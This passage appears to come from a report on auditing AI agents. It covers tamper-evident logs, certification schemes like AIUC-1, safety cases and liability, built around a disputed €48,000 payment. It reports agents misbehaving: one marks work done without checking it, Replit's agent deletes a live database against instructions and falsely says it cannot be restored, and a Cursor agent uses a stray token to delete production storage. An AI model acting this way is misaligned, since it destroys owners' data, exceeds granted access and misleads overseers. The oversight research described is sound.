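Some findings depend on how several actions relate to each other. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) considers yes-or-no questions about whether an event in a certain legal category stood in a certain relation to another event. Janssen argues that a record can settle such a question only if it contains both a typing, which assigns the recorded events to the legal categories, and the relation itself, such as that one text derives from another or that an authority was valid when someone used it.

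The main example is an information barrier, which keeps confidential knowledge about a company away from people who trade in its shares. Agent A is allowed to read the files in a deal room, where a team is preparing an unannounced takeover. Agent B is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. Suppose A reads a file at 10:02 and B sends a message at 10:12. Both actions are permitted, so a gate that checks one action at a time would allow them. The barrier failed only if information from the file was in B's message.

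What an auditor can conclude depends on the record:

- With a bare log, she sees two permitted actions ten minutes apart. This may make her suspicious, but B's message could have been about a meeting room.
- If the log has typing but no relation, she knows that A read inside information and that B wrote to traders, but not whether the two events are connected.
- If the log has the relation but no typing, she can trace the message to a note that A wrote from file 31. She cannot tell from the record whether file 31 counted as inside information or whether the recipient was on the trading side.
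- With both, she can establish that inside information reached the trading desk.

The same analysis applies to the €48,000 payment. To find the officer's approval valid, an auditor must know that the event counts as an approval by the person the policy names, that it covered this payment, and that she had not withdrawn it before the money went out. Article 12 of the AI Act, as Janssen reads it, does not expressly require a record of either the event's type or its relation to the payment.

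The criterion is necessary but not sufficient. Someone may have recorded events incorrectly or left some out. The software can also record only the derivations it can observe. It will miss a derivation when a person reads one screen and types into another, and it may lose the link when an agent summarises a file.

Some questions in Janssen's class may not need both a typing and a relation. For each of four questions, the report lists the smallest addition to a bare log that would settle it, and only the information barrier question clearly needs both. The plan for testing the criterion also includes a question that depends "on typing but not relation". It is safer to claim that a record must contain whichever of the two the question depends on.

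In the planned experiment, three panels of experts would judge the same cases. One panel would receive a bare log, another a log with derivations, and the third a log with derivations and legal types. The experts could answer yes, no or "cannot determine". The July 2026 version has no results, and Janssen does not seem to have published a later one by early December. The panel with the fullest record will probably do best, since its log contains the facts the answers depend on. A more informative result would be how often experts with a bare log answer yes or no anyway.

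### Protecting the record against changes

All of this assumes that nobody altered the record between the payment and the audit. Nian and colleagues grade a record's protection, from weakest to strongest, as none, append-only, hash-chained, or signed. A check by an outsider can be added to any of these.

An append-only log accepts new entries but does not let users delete or reorder old ones. For example, an employee who notices a wrong account number a week later cannot delete the entry and replace it. This protection depends on the storage system enforcing the restriction, and an auditor cannot tell from a copy of the log whether it did.

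Hash-chaining makes changes visible in the log itself. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls from a separate machine, each row n contains a hash computed from the previous row's hash, the row's own number and its content:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, contentₙ)

If the payment is row 412 and someone changes one digit of the account number, the row no longer matches its hash. If that person also recalculates h₄₁₂, the new hash doesn't match the one used to compute row 413's hash. A program that recomputes the chain from the beginning finds the first break. But someone with full control of the database could also recalculate every later hash, and the new chain would be consistent.

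The recorder can sign each entry or group of entries with a secret key. Someone who controls the database but lacks the key then can't produce a convincing replacement, and outsiders can verify the entries without relying on the company's software. They still have to trust whoever holds the key. If the company holds it, signatures protect the company against a dishonest administrator who lacks the key, but they don't protect the supplier against a dishonest company. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly notes that outsiders still have to trust an operator that runs an append-only log in its own domain.

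The remedy is to regularly send the latest hash outside the company, such as to an auditor or a public log. If the company later rewrites row 412, the chain will no longer lead to the hash held outside. According to *aiAuthZ*, this is the only way to detect a complete rewrite of its log. The protection starts when the hash leaves the company, so sending it hourly is better than sending it monthly.

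These measures protect a log only from the time they are applied, as Nian and colleagues point out about signing an old log. If the company signs its log on the day the supplier complains, the signature does not show that the log was unaltered during the three weeks before.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found little reporting of tamper-evident or attested traces. The works were gathered by following citations from 15 starting points, so the finding applies to that collection, not to the whole field. Companies may also have such protections without publishing them.

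### Entries that are false or missing

Even a perfectly protected entry can be wrong, just as a signed attestation can. If a faulty payment tool records the old account while the money goes to the new one, the chain preserves the incorrect entry and the signature confirms only who wrote it.

Missing entries are harder to notice, because an event that never reached the log leaves nothing to compare. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a test in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's harness keeps about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, whereas a separate log outside the harness flagged all 28. The test was small, and even if the 28 cases were a random sample, an outside log could still miss about one in ten. But the hash chain was bound to miss them, because it can reveal only changes made after an entry joins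 the chain, and in these cases the log was already wrong by then.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that a claim about an agent is easier to refute than to support. Suppose a company claims that its agent never pays more than €10,000 without approval. One authentic record of a payment over that amount, together with a complete list of approvals that doesn't include it, refutes the claim. To support the claim, an auditor needs an independent source that would have shown any violation.

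Companies already have a second record of payments in the bank statement, which shows every transfer whether or not the agent's software recorded it. An auditor can match each line of the statement with an action record, and any agent payment without a match is an omission. Few other consequential actions leave a second record that is as convenient to check. For example, a rejected job applicant's mailbox contains the rejection email, but the company cannot inspect it.

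Numbering entries helps auditors detect missing ones when no second record exists. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating systems of several agents, places recording components called witnesses at five points: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation. Each witness numbers its entries, so an auditor who finds entries 411 and 413 but not 412 knows that one is missing. This guarantee covers only channels that have a witness. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident log for agents, protects the events it receives but explicitly does not aim to guarantee that it receives them all.

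### Two designs and their cost

Two prototypes that keep tamper-evident records differ mainly in whether the system writes the entry before or after the action.

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, separate four roles: an agent plans, a gateway decides, an "effector" carries out actions, and a recorder keeps the record. Only the effector has the credentials to change anything. Before it makes a payment, it must send an entry to the recorder and wait for a sealed acknowledgement. If nothing else has those credentials, no payment can go out unrecorded.

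Each run also has a contract that sets out who asked for it, what the agent may do and until when. A program later checks five conditions:

1. The run started under a valid contract.
2. The gateway allowed every action that had an effect.
3. Nothing took effect after a refusal.
4. The chain of entries is intact.
5. The stored inputs match the ones the entries refer to.

If all five hold, the system can issue a certificate for the run. It confirms that the agent stayed within its contract, but not that the contract was sensible.

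Because the entry is written before the payment, it could describe a payment that then failed. The bank's transaction number exists only after the payment, so the company would need a second entry to record it.

In *Right to History*, Zhang argues that people are entitled to a verifiable record of what agents do on their own computers. Unlike the approach above, Zhang's prototype has the agent perform operations such as running a program first and then report the result to a trusted component called the kernel. The kernel checks the report's form and the agent's permissions, but not whether the report is true. Zhang compares this to the public logs of web certificates, which record what an issuer claims to have issued. For a payment, the agent's report would be weak evidence without the bank's confirmation.

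Zhang's log uses a Merkle tree. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains. To prove that one entry belongs to a log of 10,000, the company needs to show only the neighbouring hash at each level. The tree has 14 levels, because 2¹⁴ is the first power of two above 10,000. Each hash is 32 bytes, so the proof is 14 × 32 = 448 bytes. The supplier could verify the record of its own payment without seeing the other 9,999 entries.

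| | Rhodes and Kang | Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| When the entry is made | Before the effect | After the agent's report, for actions it runs itself |
| Actions outside the agent's permissions | Recorded as refusals | Refused without an entry |
| Protection | Hash chain and signatures | Merkle tree |
| Added or measured time | About 2.7 ms per run | Median of 0.7 to 1.3 ms per action |
| Measured size | 1.1 KB per run of eight events, compressed, without stored inputs | 448 bytes per proof at 10,000 entries |
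| Whom outsiders must trust | Whoever controls the gateway and the recorder | Whoever has full control of the computer |

The times are not directly comparable because the researchers used different computers and measured different operations, but both are too short for users to notice. Rhodes and Kang report that the time for a single simple action rose from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds, an overhead of 65.9%. For a batch of 50 parallel actions, the overhead was 4.4%.

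Zhang's prototype handles about 400 actions a second, enough for one person. But it reads every stored hash whenever it builds a proof or adds an entry, and a test with 100,000 entries proved impractical. A company whose agents make 20,000 tool calls a day would reach that number in five days. Zhang attributes the problem to the implementation and expects better loading of the hashes to fix it.

The refusals missing from the permanent log matter more for governance. If the purchasing agent tries to use a tool it has no permission for, Zhang's kernel blocks the attempt but doesn't log it. The kernel does log a person's refusal of a held action. Under the October 2026 key practices for incidents, a blocked attempt may count as a near-miss, which the company would want to investigate. Zhang notes that the kernel could optionally record such attempts.

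The tests provide only limited support for the designs. Rhodes and Kang ran 10,000 trials with altered records and 10,000 with actions that had skipped the gateway, and their checker rejected all of them. They acknowledge that it does so by construction, since it looks for exactly these faults. Both prototypes ran on single computers, and their own developers evaluated them.

### When the logs are gone

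Sometimes an auditor has only the text the agents wrote, for instance because someone copied their report into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to mark the text as agents produce it. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. An auditor with the keys can later slide a window along the text and calculate which agent's pattern fits best.

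In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to the right agent. The final text was unaltered but had no labels showing which agent wrote what. Two existing marking methods reached roughly 74% to 84% in the same tests, and language models that guessed from the text stayed below 33%.

In a separate test, researchers removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed tasks and tried to identify which agent was responsible for each failure. Depending on the procedure, they were correct in 21.51% to 24.45% of cases with the marks and in 0% to 4.17% without them.

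The accuracy figures of about 85% and about 22% come from different tasks and different data, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of removing names. The first is for recognising who wrote a passage, and the second is for deciding who caused a failure. The fair comparison for the second figure is with the same procedures when names were intact, which identified the responsible agent in only 33% to 54% of cases. By that comparison, the marks recover about half of what the names provided. Still, a method that is wrong more than three times in four can suggest where to look but should not be used to assign blame.

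The method works only if every agent cooperates in advance, and heavy rewriting gradually destroys the marks. It would also be little help with the €48,000 payment, because a tool call contains hardly any text. The company would do better to collect the bank statement, the accounting entries and the officer's emails. But none of these records would restore a field such as the policy version if the company never recorded it.

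### Privacy, secrets and stated reasons

Good records take up little space, so storage is a weak reason not to keep them. By Rhodes and Kang's figures, 10,000 runs a day for 30 days take up about 330 MB. Stored inputs, such as documents and tool results, may add 10 to 100 times as much, or up to about 33 GB.

The content of those inputs is a more serious problem. The hiring agent's record may include CVs, and the purchasing agent's may include bank details and rival suppliers' prices. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full records can conflict with data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should hold no more personal data than it needs. They do not work out a solution. A log designed to prevent deletion conflicts even more directly with the right to have personal data erased.

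*aiAuthZ* partly solves this by storing the sensitive content in encrypted form, while the hash chain covers only digests of that content and the decisions. When the retention period ends, the software clears the content, keeps the row and adds an entry recording the deletion, and the chain still verifies. This works for long documents, but a digest of something predictable, such as a sum of money, can reveal the content, because anyone can hash every plausible sum and compare the results. Adding a random value before hashing, and deleting that value with the content, would prevent this.

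Deletion also removes evidence. Once the software deletes the account number, an auditor can prove that the officer approved a payment but not where the money was supposed to go. The company should keep the content for as long as someone could reasonably dispute the payment.

Records can contain trade secrets, so a company needs to control who sees each part. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the content of each event by default and lets the company disclose events individually. The supplier's auditor could then read the entry for the €48,000 payment but not the competing quotes.

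A company can also keep detailed records for fewer actions. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026) recommends a detailed case file only when a model's output changes a consequential step compared with the ordinary process. For the purchasing agent, this would mean a full bundle for payments and a short entry for most reads. But a read can be part of a breach, as the information barrier shows, so records of reads from confidential sources need enough detail to trace where the information went.

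The agent's own explanation deserves the least weight of anything in the record, because it comes from the party under examination. If the agent writes that it paid because the officer had approved, the approval still has to be verified. The coding agent that Khan and Kumar K S studied often marked work as done without checking it. Wang and colleagues distinguish what influenced a decision from what supports it, and note that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. An explanation could therefore accurately report what influenced the agent and still provide no evidence that the payment was authorised.

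The agent's explanations are still worth keeping if the company can lawfully keep them, because they may suggest which document misled the agent. The record should label them as the agent's statements and keep them separate from what other systems observed. None of the seven elements of the minimum bundle requires an explanation.

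## Auditing and certifying agent deployments

An auditor who has the bank statement and a complete action record can settle the dispute about the €48,000 payment. Few outsiders see such evidence. An insurer, or another company that wants to buy the same purchasing agent, is more likely to see a certificate, and the certificate's value depends on what the certifier examined before issuing it.

### Four kinds of examination

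An audit examines evidence to establish what a system did and whether it complied with stated rules. A certification is an outside body's statement that a system or organisation met a named standard when that body examined it. Both should provide assurance, meaning justified confidence based on evidence that others can examine. People confuse these terms in everyday use, so a supplier who hears that the company's AI "is certified" may well think that somebody has checked the payments.

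| Examination | What someone examines | What an outsider can conclude about the €48,000 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying a management system | How an organisation runs its AI work, including its policies, roles and risk assessments | Somebody is responsible for the payment rule and reviews it; nothing follows about this payment |
| Certifying a product | One agent, as configured at the time | The agent had ways to restrict payments, and they worked in tests; the company may have set them loosely |
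| Auditing a deployment | The agent as this company uses it, with its tools, permissions and records over a period | Payments above €10,000 generally had, or lacked, the finance officer's approval |
| Checking one action | The record of this payment | The officer did, or did not, approve this amount to this account |

Checking an individual payment gives the most definite answer, but only about that payment. A prospective buyer can learn almost nothing from it about how the agent would handle her own invoices, so a product certificate is more useful to her.

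An audit can also miss violations if the auditor checks only a sample. Suppose the agent made 300 payments above €10,000 last year and the auditor draws 30 at random. If 15 of the 300 lacked approval, the sample has about an 80% chance of containing at least one. If only the €48,000 payment lacked approval, the chance is 10%. With good action records, software can compare all 300 payments with the list of approvals, so the auditor has little reason to sample for a rule this simple.

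### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is the best-known basis for certifying how an organisation manages AI. It lets a company decide for itself which payments need approval. The international bodies that publish the standard leave certification to separate bodies, which audit the organisations. National accreditation bodies check the certifiers. The market is young; Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits AI companies, reports that the US accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for the standard in September 2024. A certificate normally runs for three years, with a shorter audit each year.

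The certificate covers only the part of the organisation named in it. If the software firm that supplied the purchasing agent holds one for its development team, an outsider learns nothing from it about the finance department of the company using the agent. The auditor may ask to see the firm's test results but does not have to test how the agent behaves.

### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American firm, wrote AIUC-1, a private standard for individual agents. The company describes the standard in its *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. The 15 July release has 51 active requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. The last area has only two requirements, both about misuse, such as help with cyberattacks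 or weapons of mass destruction.

Three requirements matter most for the €48,000 payment. B006 requires safeguards to prevent agents from acting beyond their intended scope and authorised privileges. D003 covers unsafe tool calls, and E015 covers logs. Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls as "shoulds" and "mays", and the "mays" are optional for the company seeking certification.

| Requirement | Controls listed as "should" | Controls listed as "may" |
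|---|---|---|
| B006, unauthorised actions | Restrict the agent to approved services; monitor attempts to go further | Check each tool call against policy before it runs |
| D003, unsafe tool calls | Allow only approved functions; validate arguments; cap transactions; track all tool calls | Require human approval for sensitive operations |
| E015, logs | Record inputs, processing steps and outputs; control storage and access | Record the full chain, including approvals; make the log tamper-evident |

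A certified purchasing agent could therefore pay the €48,000 without asking the finance officer if its transaction cap is high enough and its provider did not select human approval. AIUC's example of an agent attempting an unauthorised refund also includes human approval only "where selected". The standard includes some checks before a call runs, such as validating its arguments, but Joshi and colleagues object that requirements such as B006 do not specify how software should turn them into a decision about each action.

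Certification has four main steps:

1. The company decides which agents to submit. Schellman, an accredited auditor, says that organisations with several agents typically start with the ones that carry the highest risk.
2. An accredited outside auditor examines evidence that the applicable controls exist, such as configurations and activity logs.
3. AIUC tests the agent. Schellman describes thousands of adversarial scenarios derived from real incidents, while Intercom, which makes customer-service software, mentions more than a thousand.
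4. AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate.

AIUC-1 certification typically takes four to ten weeks, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, Intercom's customer-service agent business. The certificate is valid for 12 months, as long as technical testing takes place at least every three months.

The holders include Fin, the legal AI company Harvey and the coding tools Cursor and Lovable, all named by KPMG when it announced its own certificate. KPMG's certificate covers only one internal agent, which interviews staff by voice to collect their expertise, CFO Dive reports. In May, CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) reported a certificate for agents that help accountants carry out audits. The certified product most similar to the purchasing agent is probably from BlackLine, an accounting software company. BlackLine calls it the first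 certified "agentic financial operations platform", according to Bramwell's *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (2026).

In October, AIUC and the American accountants' institute AICPA announced a joint assurance certification for the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026). AICPA is also responsible for SOC 2, the security report that many software buyers already request from suppliers. Sensiba became a fully accredited AIUC-1 assessor in November (Sensiba, 2026).

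An AIUC-1 certificate does not itself insure anyone, although the "underwriting" in AIUC's name refers to insurance. According to *AIUC-1 Explained* by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, insurance is a separate purchase and AIUC earns commission on a partner insurer's business.

### Safety cases

A certificate shows that a system met a list of requirements, but those requirements may not be enough for a particular use. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's safeguards make it acceptably safe for a given use and setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft.

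For the purchasing agent, the main claim could be that it never pays an invoice above €10,000 without the finance officer's approval. Four narrower claims would support it:

1. Every route to the payment tool leads through the policy gate. The evidence is a complete list of the credentials that can make payments, plus tests of the connections.
2. The gate holds every such payment until it has a valid approval. The evidence is a set of test results that includes invoices paid in several parts.
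3. Only the officer can issue a valid approval. The evidence is the record of who holds the signing key.
4. The company notices if any of this stops being true. The evidence is a monthly comparison of the bank statement with the action records.

If an administrator gives a second agent its own access to the bank in March, the first claim becomes false that day, even though every safeguard on the original list still exists. A reviewer can find this weakness because the claims the argument depends on are written down. She can also see that the officer could approve a payment to a fraudster while all four claims remain true, so the argument doesn't cover that risk.

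AIUC recommends something similar for high-risk uses of AI in finance. An institution would write down a conclusion about its own deployment, identifying the system, the limits it must operate within, the evidence considered, the remaining risks, the person accountable for the decision, and the changes that would require a new assessment.

AIUC adds that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether such a deployment is properly controlled. Even if the model's developer had an excellent safety case, a company that connects the model to its payment system would need a second argument about its own tools, permissions and staff.

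The main weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the system to go into service. Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft, had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the case had missed key dangers, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. A company could make the same mistake with an agent that has already paid thousands of invoices correctly. An outside reviewer should therefore look for hazards the safety case has missed, as well as checking the evidence for those it lists.

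### The Auditability Card

A much shorter document could at least tell a buyer what evidence an agent leaves. Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card with six questions. They modelled it on model cards, the standard summaries that developers publish about AI models. For the purchasing agent, a card might read:

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | All tool calls, with full arguments and results |
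| Which phases of a run does it cover? | Proposals, refusals, approvals and payments; not retries inside the model provider's service |
| Which policies can software check from the record? | The €10,000 rule and the match between invoice and order; not whether a purchase was sensible |
| What chain of responsibility is available? | The employee, the agent and the approving officer |
| What protects the record against changes? | Signed entries, with the latest hash sent to an outside auditor every hour |
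| What happens if logs are missing? | The company can reconstruct payments from bank statements, but not approvals |

Nian and colleagues filled in a sample card for their own policy gate, Aegis. They state that Aegis has no built-in way to recover missing logs, a limitation buyers would rarely find on a product page. They want research papers, benchmarks and libraries of agent skills to include the card, and they suggest that agent software generate part of it automatically from its configuration.

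However, providers fill in the card themselves. It describes what a system is supposed to record, and a provider can fill it in wrongly or leave it unchanged after an update. An auditor already examining the agent for a certificate could check the card's answers with little extra work. This would suit AIUC-1, which has an optional requirement for documents about how a system works.

### What developers disclose

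The latest edition of the AI Agent Index (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) suggests that buyers have little public evidence about the safety of agents. Of the 30 prominent agents it documents, the developers of 25 had disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 had no information about third-party testing. Some developers may have run tests without publishing them, but customers cannot rely on tests they don't know about. The index also predates several of the certificates above.

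The code of open-source agents can provide some evidence when developers publish none. Nian and colleagues report scanning six projects with Agent Audit, which searches source code for known patterns of security weakness without running it. The scan produced 617 findings and classed 269 of them (44%) as critical. About 64% of all findings concerned tools that accept unvalidated input from the language model. An example would be a purchasing agent's payment tool that accepts any account number the model writes.

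The scan measured security, which the researchers acknowledge is different from auditability. A project with no findings might keep no logs at all, so it could be harder to audit than a badly secured project that keeps excellent ones. The researchers argue that the two are connected because unvalidated inputs and missing authentication make records less trustworthy. This is plausible, but the scan did not measure how much of any run an auditor could reconstruct.

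Nian and colleagues also call the result a conservative lower bound, which seems too strong. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier, and a search of source code can raise false alarms. The six projects include a 2023 simulation of characters in a small town and a benchmark for machine-learning research, so they are a poor guide to commercial agents that pay invoices. The researchers built the scanner themselves and concede that independent replication would strengthen their case. They have not yet done a complete audit of any deployed system.

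### Does a certificate predict behaviour?

Buyers care about a certificate mainly because they expect it to indicate how the agent will behave. But Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG, which holds a certificate, told CFO Dive that it "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks".

An agent may pass a test and still fail at the same task later, which is one reason to treat test results with caution. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability (success under given conditions) from reliability (consistent success across repeated trials). They note that language models can lose track of a task over longer contexts and are sensitive to small changes in a prompt's wording.

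Suppose the purchasing agent handles 99% of invoices correctly. It would have about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of completing a 20-invoice test without an error, but at 1,000 invoices a month it would make about ten mistakes each month.

The agent's behaviour also depends on its model. If the provider switched to a different model to save money, the agent could behave differently while keeping the same name and tools. A certificate should therefore name the model version the testers examined.

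Testing an agent alone cannot show how it will behave once the company connects it to others. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can emerge from interactions between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach, and they list multi-agent evaluation as a gap in current methods. The supplier's invoicing agent and the company's purchasing agent may each have a certificate even though nobody has tested them together.

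Certification can still be a useful guide to the future, because some safeguards do not depend on how the agent tends to behave. A transaction cap in the payment tool stops an over-limit transfer of €48,000 whether the agent misread the invoice or relied on false information from another agent. Evidence that the cap exists, and that the agent cannot change it, should remain valid as long as the configuration stays the same. A low error rate in tests is more easily invalidated as evidence, because it depends on the agent's behavior. A certificate would be more informative if it reported the two kinds of evidence separately.

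### Independence

Under ISO/IEC 42001, different bodies write the standard, accredit the auditors and issue the certificates. AIUC does all three for AIUC-1, and also runs the technical tests. Outside auditors examine the controls, but they depend on AIUC for accreditation. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* argues that a new certification has to earn credibility through repeated scrutiny, and that AIUC-1 is at the start of that process.

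AIUC's connection with insurance could make its tests stricter or more lenient. An insurer that pays for agents' mistakes has good reason to want strict tests, but a commission presumably grows with the amount of insurance sold, whether or not the agents behave well.

AIUC discloses its commercial interest and is fairly frank about the limits of certification. It told the Financial Stability Board that certification "should not be treated as synonymous with assurance" of a particular deployment, and that the institution using an agent remains accountable for it. It also warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". For example, if AIUC's tests included no suppliers whose bank details had recently changed, every certified purchasing agent could have the same undetected weakness.

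### Access

An independent auditor also needs access to the evidence. Nian and colleagues cite work by Abeba Birhane and others (2024) on structural barriers that can deny auditors the access and resources they need. In the purchasing case, the provider may regard its prompts and test results as trade secrets, and the company may not want to show outsiders its bank records. The auditor needs evidence from both, because the provider's records don't show whether the officer approves payments, and the company's may not show which model was running. At a minimum, the audit report should list the evidence the auditor requested and did not receive.

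Customers may see even less evidence than auditors do. AIUC suggests that an institution consider an outside assessor when the assessor can obtain evidence the institution could not reasonably get itself. But the assessor may have to leave confidential evidence out of the published report, so readers must trust the assessor's judgement. A second assessor with the same access could check the first one's conclusions without making the evidence public.

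### Expiry after updates

An annual certificate with tests every three months suits agents better than a three-year one, but an agent can still change a lot between tests. Suppose AIUC tests the purchasing agent on 1 April. The provider replaces the model on 10 April, the company raises the transaction limit in May, and the agent pays the €48,000 in June. The certificate may still be valid then, although no outsider has tested the agent since these changes.

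AIUC-1 partly addresses this. Requirement E004 calls for an accountable person to approve changes such as a new model, a substantial change to the main prompt or the removal of a safeguard, and C002 calls for internal tests before such changes take effect. The requirements do not make an outside test a condition of each change. E004's examples do not include new tools or higher payment limits, although a company could treat these as workflow changes.

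AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board lists many more changes that should trigger reassessment, including changes to connected tools, credentials, transaction authority and approval thresholds. AIUC prefers targeted reassessment to a full re-examination when the company can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. After the company raised its payment limit, for instance, an auditor could repeat the tests of the payment rule without retesting the privacy controls.

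Software could also help enforce this. If the certificate contained a hash of the configuration AIUC tested, the policy gate could compare it with a hash of the running configuration before each large payment. If the two differed, the gate could send the payment to the finance officer, though a mismatch would not prove that anything was wrong.

### The case for certification

Without certificates, each buyer would have to test agents or trust the seller. A small company cannot run thousands of adversarial scenarios on a purchasing agent, and it would be wasteful for 500 customers of the same product to repeat the same tests. An outside examination also gives providers a reason to fix basic faults before they lose a sale. D003 directly addresses unvalidated tool inputs, the most common problem in the Agent Audit scan.

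Private certification also fills some of the gaps in public rules. Joshi and colleagues point out that the model risk guidance US banking regulators issued in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI but leaves each bank responsible for governing it. A bank that wants to compare two agents must therefore look outside that guidance for criteria, and private certification is one possible source.

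The strongest argument against certification is that it might replace better checks. A finance director who has paid for a certified agent may see no need to audit her own deployment. This risk comes from reading too much into the certificate, and a more specific certificate would reduce it. A buyer can ask the provider for the full assessment report and check it for the model version, the connected tools, the optional controls selected and any open findings. For the purchasing agent, the finance director should first find out whether the provider selected human approval for payments, and above what amount.

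## Who answers for harm when an action was reviewed

Suppose the provider did select human approval for payments, and the €48,000 still went to a fraudster. The fraudster owes the money back but has probably disappeared with it, so someone else has to bear the loss. The company still owes the supplier €48,000, because paying a stranger does not normally settle a debt. The finance officer is easy to blame because her name is on the approval.

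### Cause, responsibility and liability

In the simplest sense, someone causes a harm if it would not have happened without what they did. By that test, the employee, the officer, the model provider and the operator of the payment system all helped cause the loss, so causation alone does little to identify who should answer for it. Someone is responsible for a harm if they had a duty to prevent it and enough knowledge and control to do so. Someone is legally liable if a law or contract requires them to pay compensation or a penalty.

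A party can meet one of these tests and fail another. An employer is generally liable for an employee's careless acts at work, even if it chose and supervised the employee carefully. The officer may be responsible for a careless approval and still owe her employer nothing. German labour courts, for example, generally excuse employees from compensating their employer for slight negligence. The agent helped cause the loss but cannot be liable for it, because it has no legal personality and owns nothing.

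### The problem of many hands

Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many-hands problem", in which responsibility, control and knowledge are so fragmented that no participant sees all the risks. In the purchasing case, at least five parties could have prevented the loss, and each may have lacked a fact that another had.

| Party | What it could have changed | What it may not have known |
|---|---|---|
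| Model provider | How readily the model requests a payment after a change of bank details | That this customer had connected a payment tool |
| System provider | Which facts an approval request displays by default | The company's €10,000 rule |
| Deployer | The agent's permissions, the rule at the gate and the officer's workload | Why the model requested the payment |
| Approving officer | Whether this payment went out | Anything the request left out |
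| Tool owner | Whether the payment tool accepts a call without a signed permit | The invoice behind the payment |

The AI Act divides duties among such parties, assuming that those downstream can manage risks with information from those upstream. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this assumption may fail when the information comes too late or lacks detail, and that downstream companies also need the technical means to monitor or override an agent. For example, a warning about changed bank details in the provider's manual would be of little use to a company that could not add a check for them.

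Parties can still be responsible for harm when many others were involved. Each row of the table lists a specific change that could have stopped the payment. It is hard to prove which safeguard failed when the evidence belongs to several organisations.

### Three versions of the same loss

In one version, nobody reviewed the payment. The officer is not responsible, because she never saw a request. If the €10,000 rule existed only in the policy manual, the company should bear the loss, because it gave the agent access to the payment tool without connecting the rule to it. If the provider had sold a gate that was supposed to hold such payments and the gate let this one through, the company probably has a contract claim against the provider. The deciding evidence would be the gate's configuration that day, its verdict on the call and the provider's written description of the product. A list of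 everyone with payment credentials would also matter, since an administrator may have opened a route around a working gate.

In another version, the officer approved a request that listed the supplier and the amount but not the change of bank details. Her approval helped cause the payment, but she could not have considered a change she was not shown. Responsibility falls mainly on whoever decided what the request displayed. That is the provider if its software could not show the change, and the company if it had switched that field off. The officer would still share responsibility if company procedure required her to open the supplier's record first and she had time to do so. The best evidence is a copy of the request as it appeared on her screen, which the minimum evidence bundle in *Beyond Task Success* does not include. Without that copy, the provider, the company and the officer could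 each give a different account of what she saw.

Now suppose the request did show the change, together with a signed statement from the treasury that the supplier had confirmed the new account by phone. The statement was false. The officer acted reasonably in relying on it, so the allocation depends on why it was false:

- If the treasury employee never phoned, the phone system's records should reveal it.
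- If the employee phoned a number the fraudster had supplied, the same records show which number it was.
- If someone stole the signing key, the log of the key's use may show when and from which computer.

Between the company and the supplier, the company bears the loss in the first two cases, whatever it does about the employee. In the third, who bears the loss depends on who was supposed to protect the key.

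The result may differ if the false confirmation came from the supplier's own systems. In *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), one car dealer paid a fraudster who had hacked the other dealer's email. A US federal appeals court sent the case back to the trial court to determine whose lack of care had contributed to the loss. The case did not involve AI, but the use of an agent would probably not change the analysis.

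The bank's records matter in all three versions. Under the EU's Instant Payments Regulation, a bank that fails to compare the name and account number as required must generally refund a payment that goes to the wrong account as a result, but a bank that warned the company of a mismatch generally owes it nothing.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had not approved the deletion. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but no software enforced that instruction. The main public record was the conversation, which Lemkin published. In it, the agent admitted the deletion and wrongly told him that he could not restore the data.

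Lemkin did restore it, so he lost mostly time. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, promised a refund and announced that Replit would separate customers' test databases from their live ones. Replit accepted much of the responsibility without a court case.

The second incident happened in late April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a credential problem. The agent found an access token for PocketOS's cloud hosting in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete the storage volume containing the live database. Nobody had asked for the deletion. According to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026), the deletion took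 nine seconds, and the agent then produced an apology.

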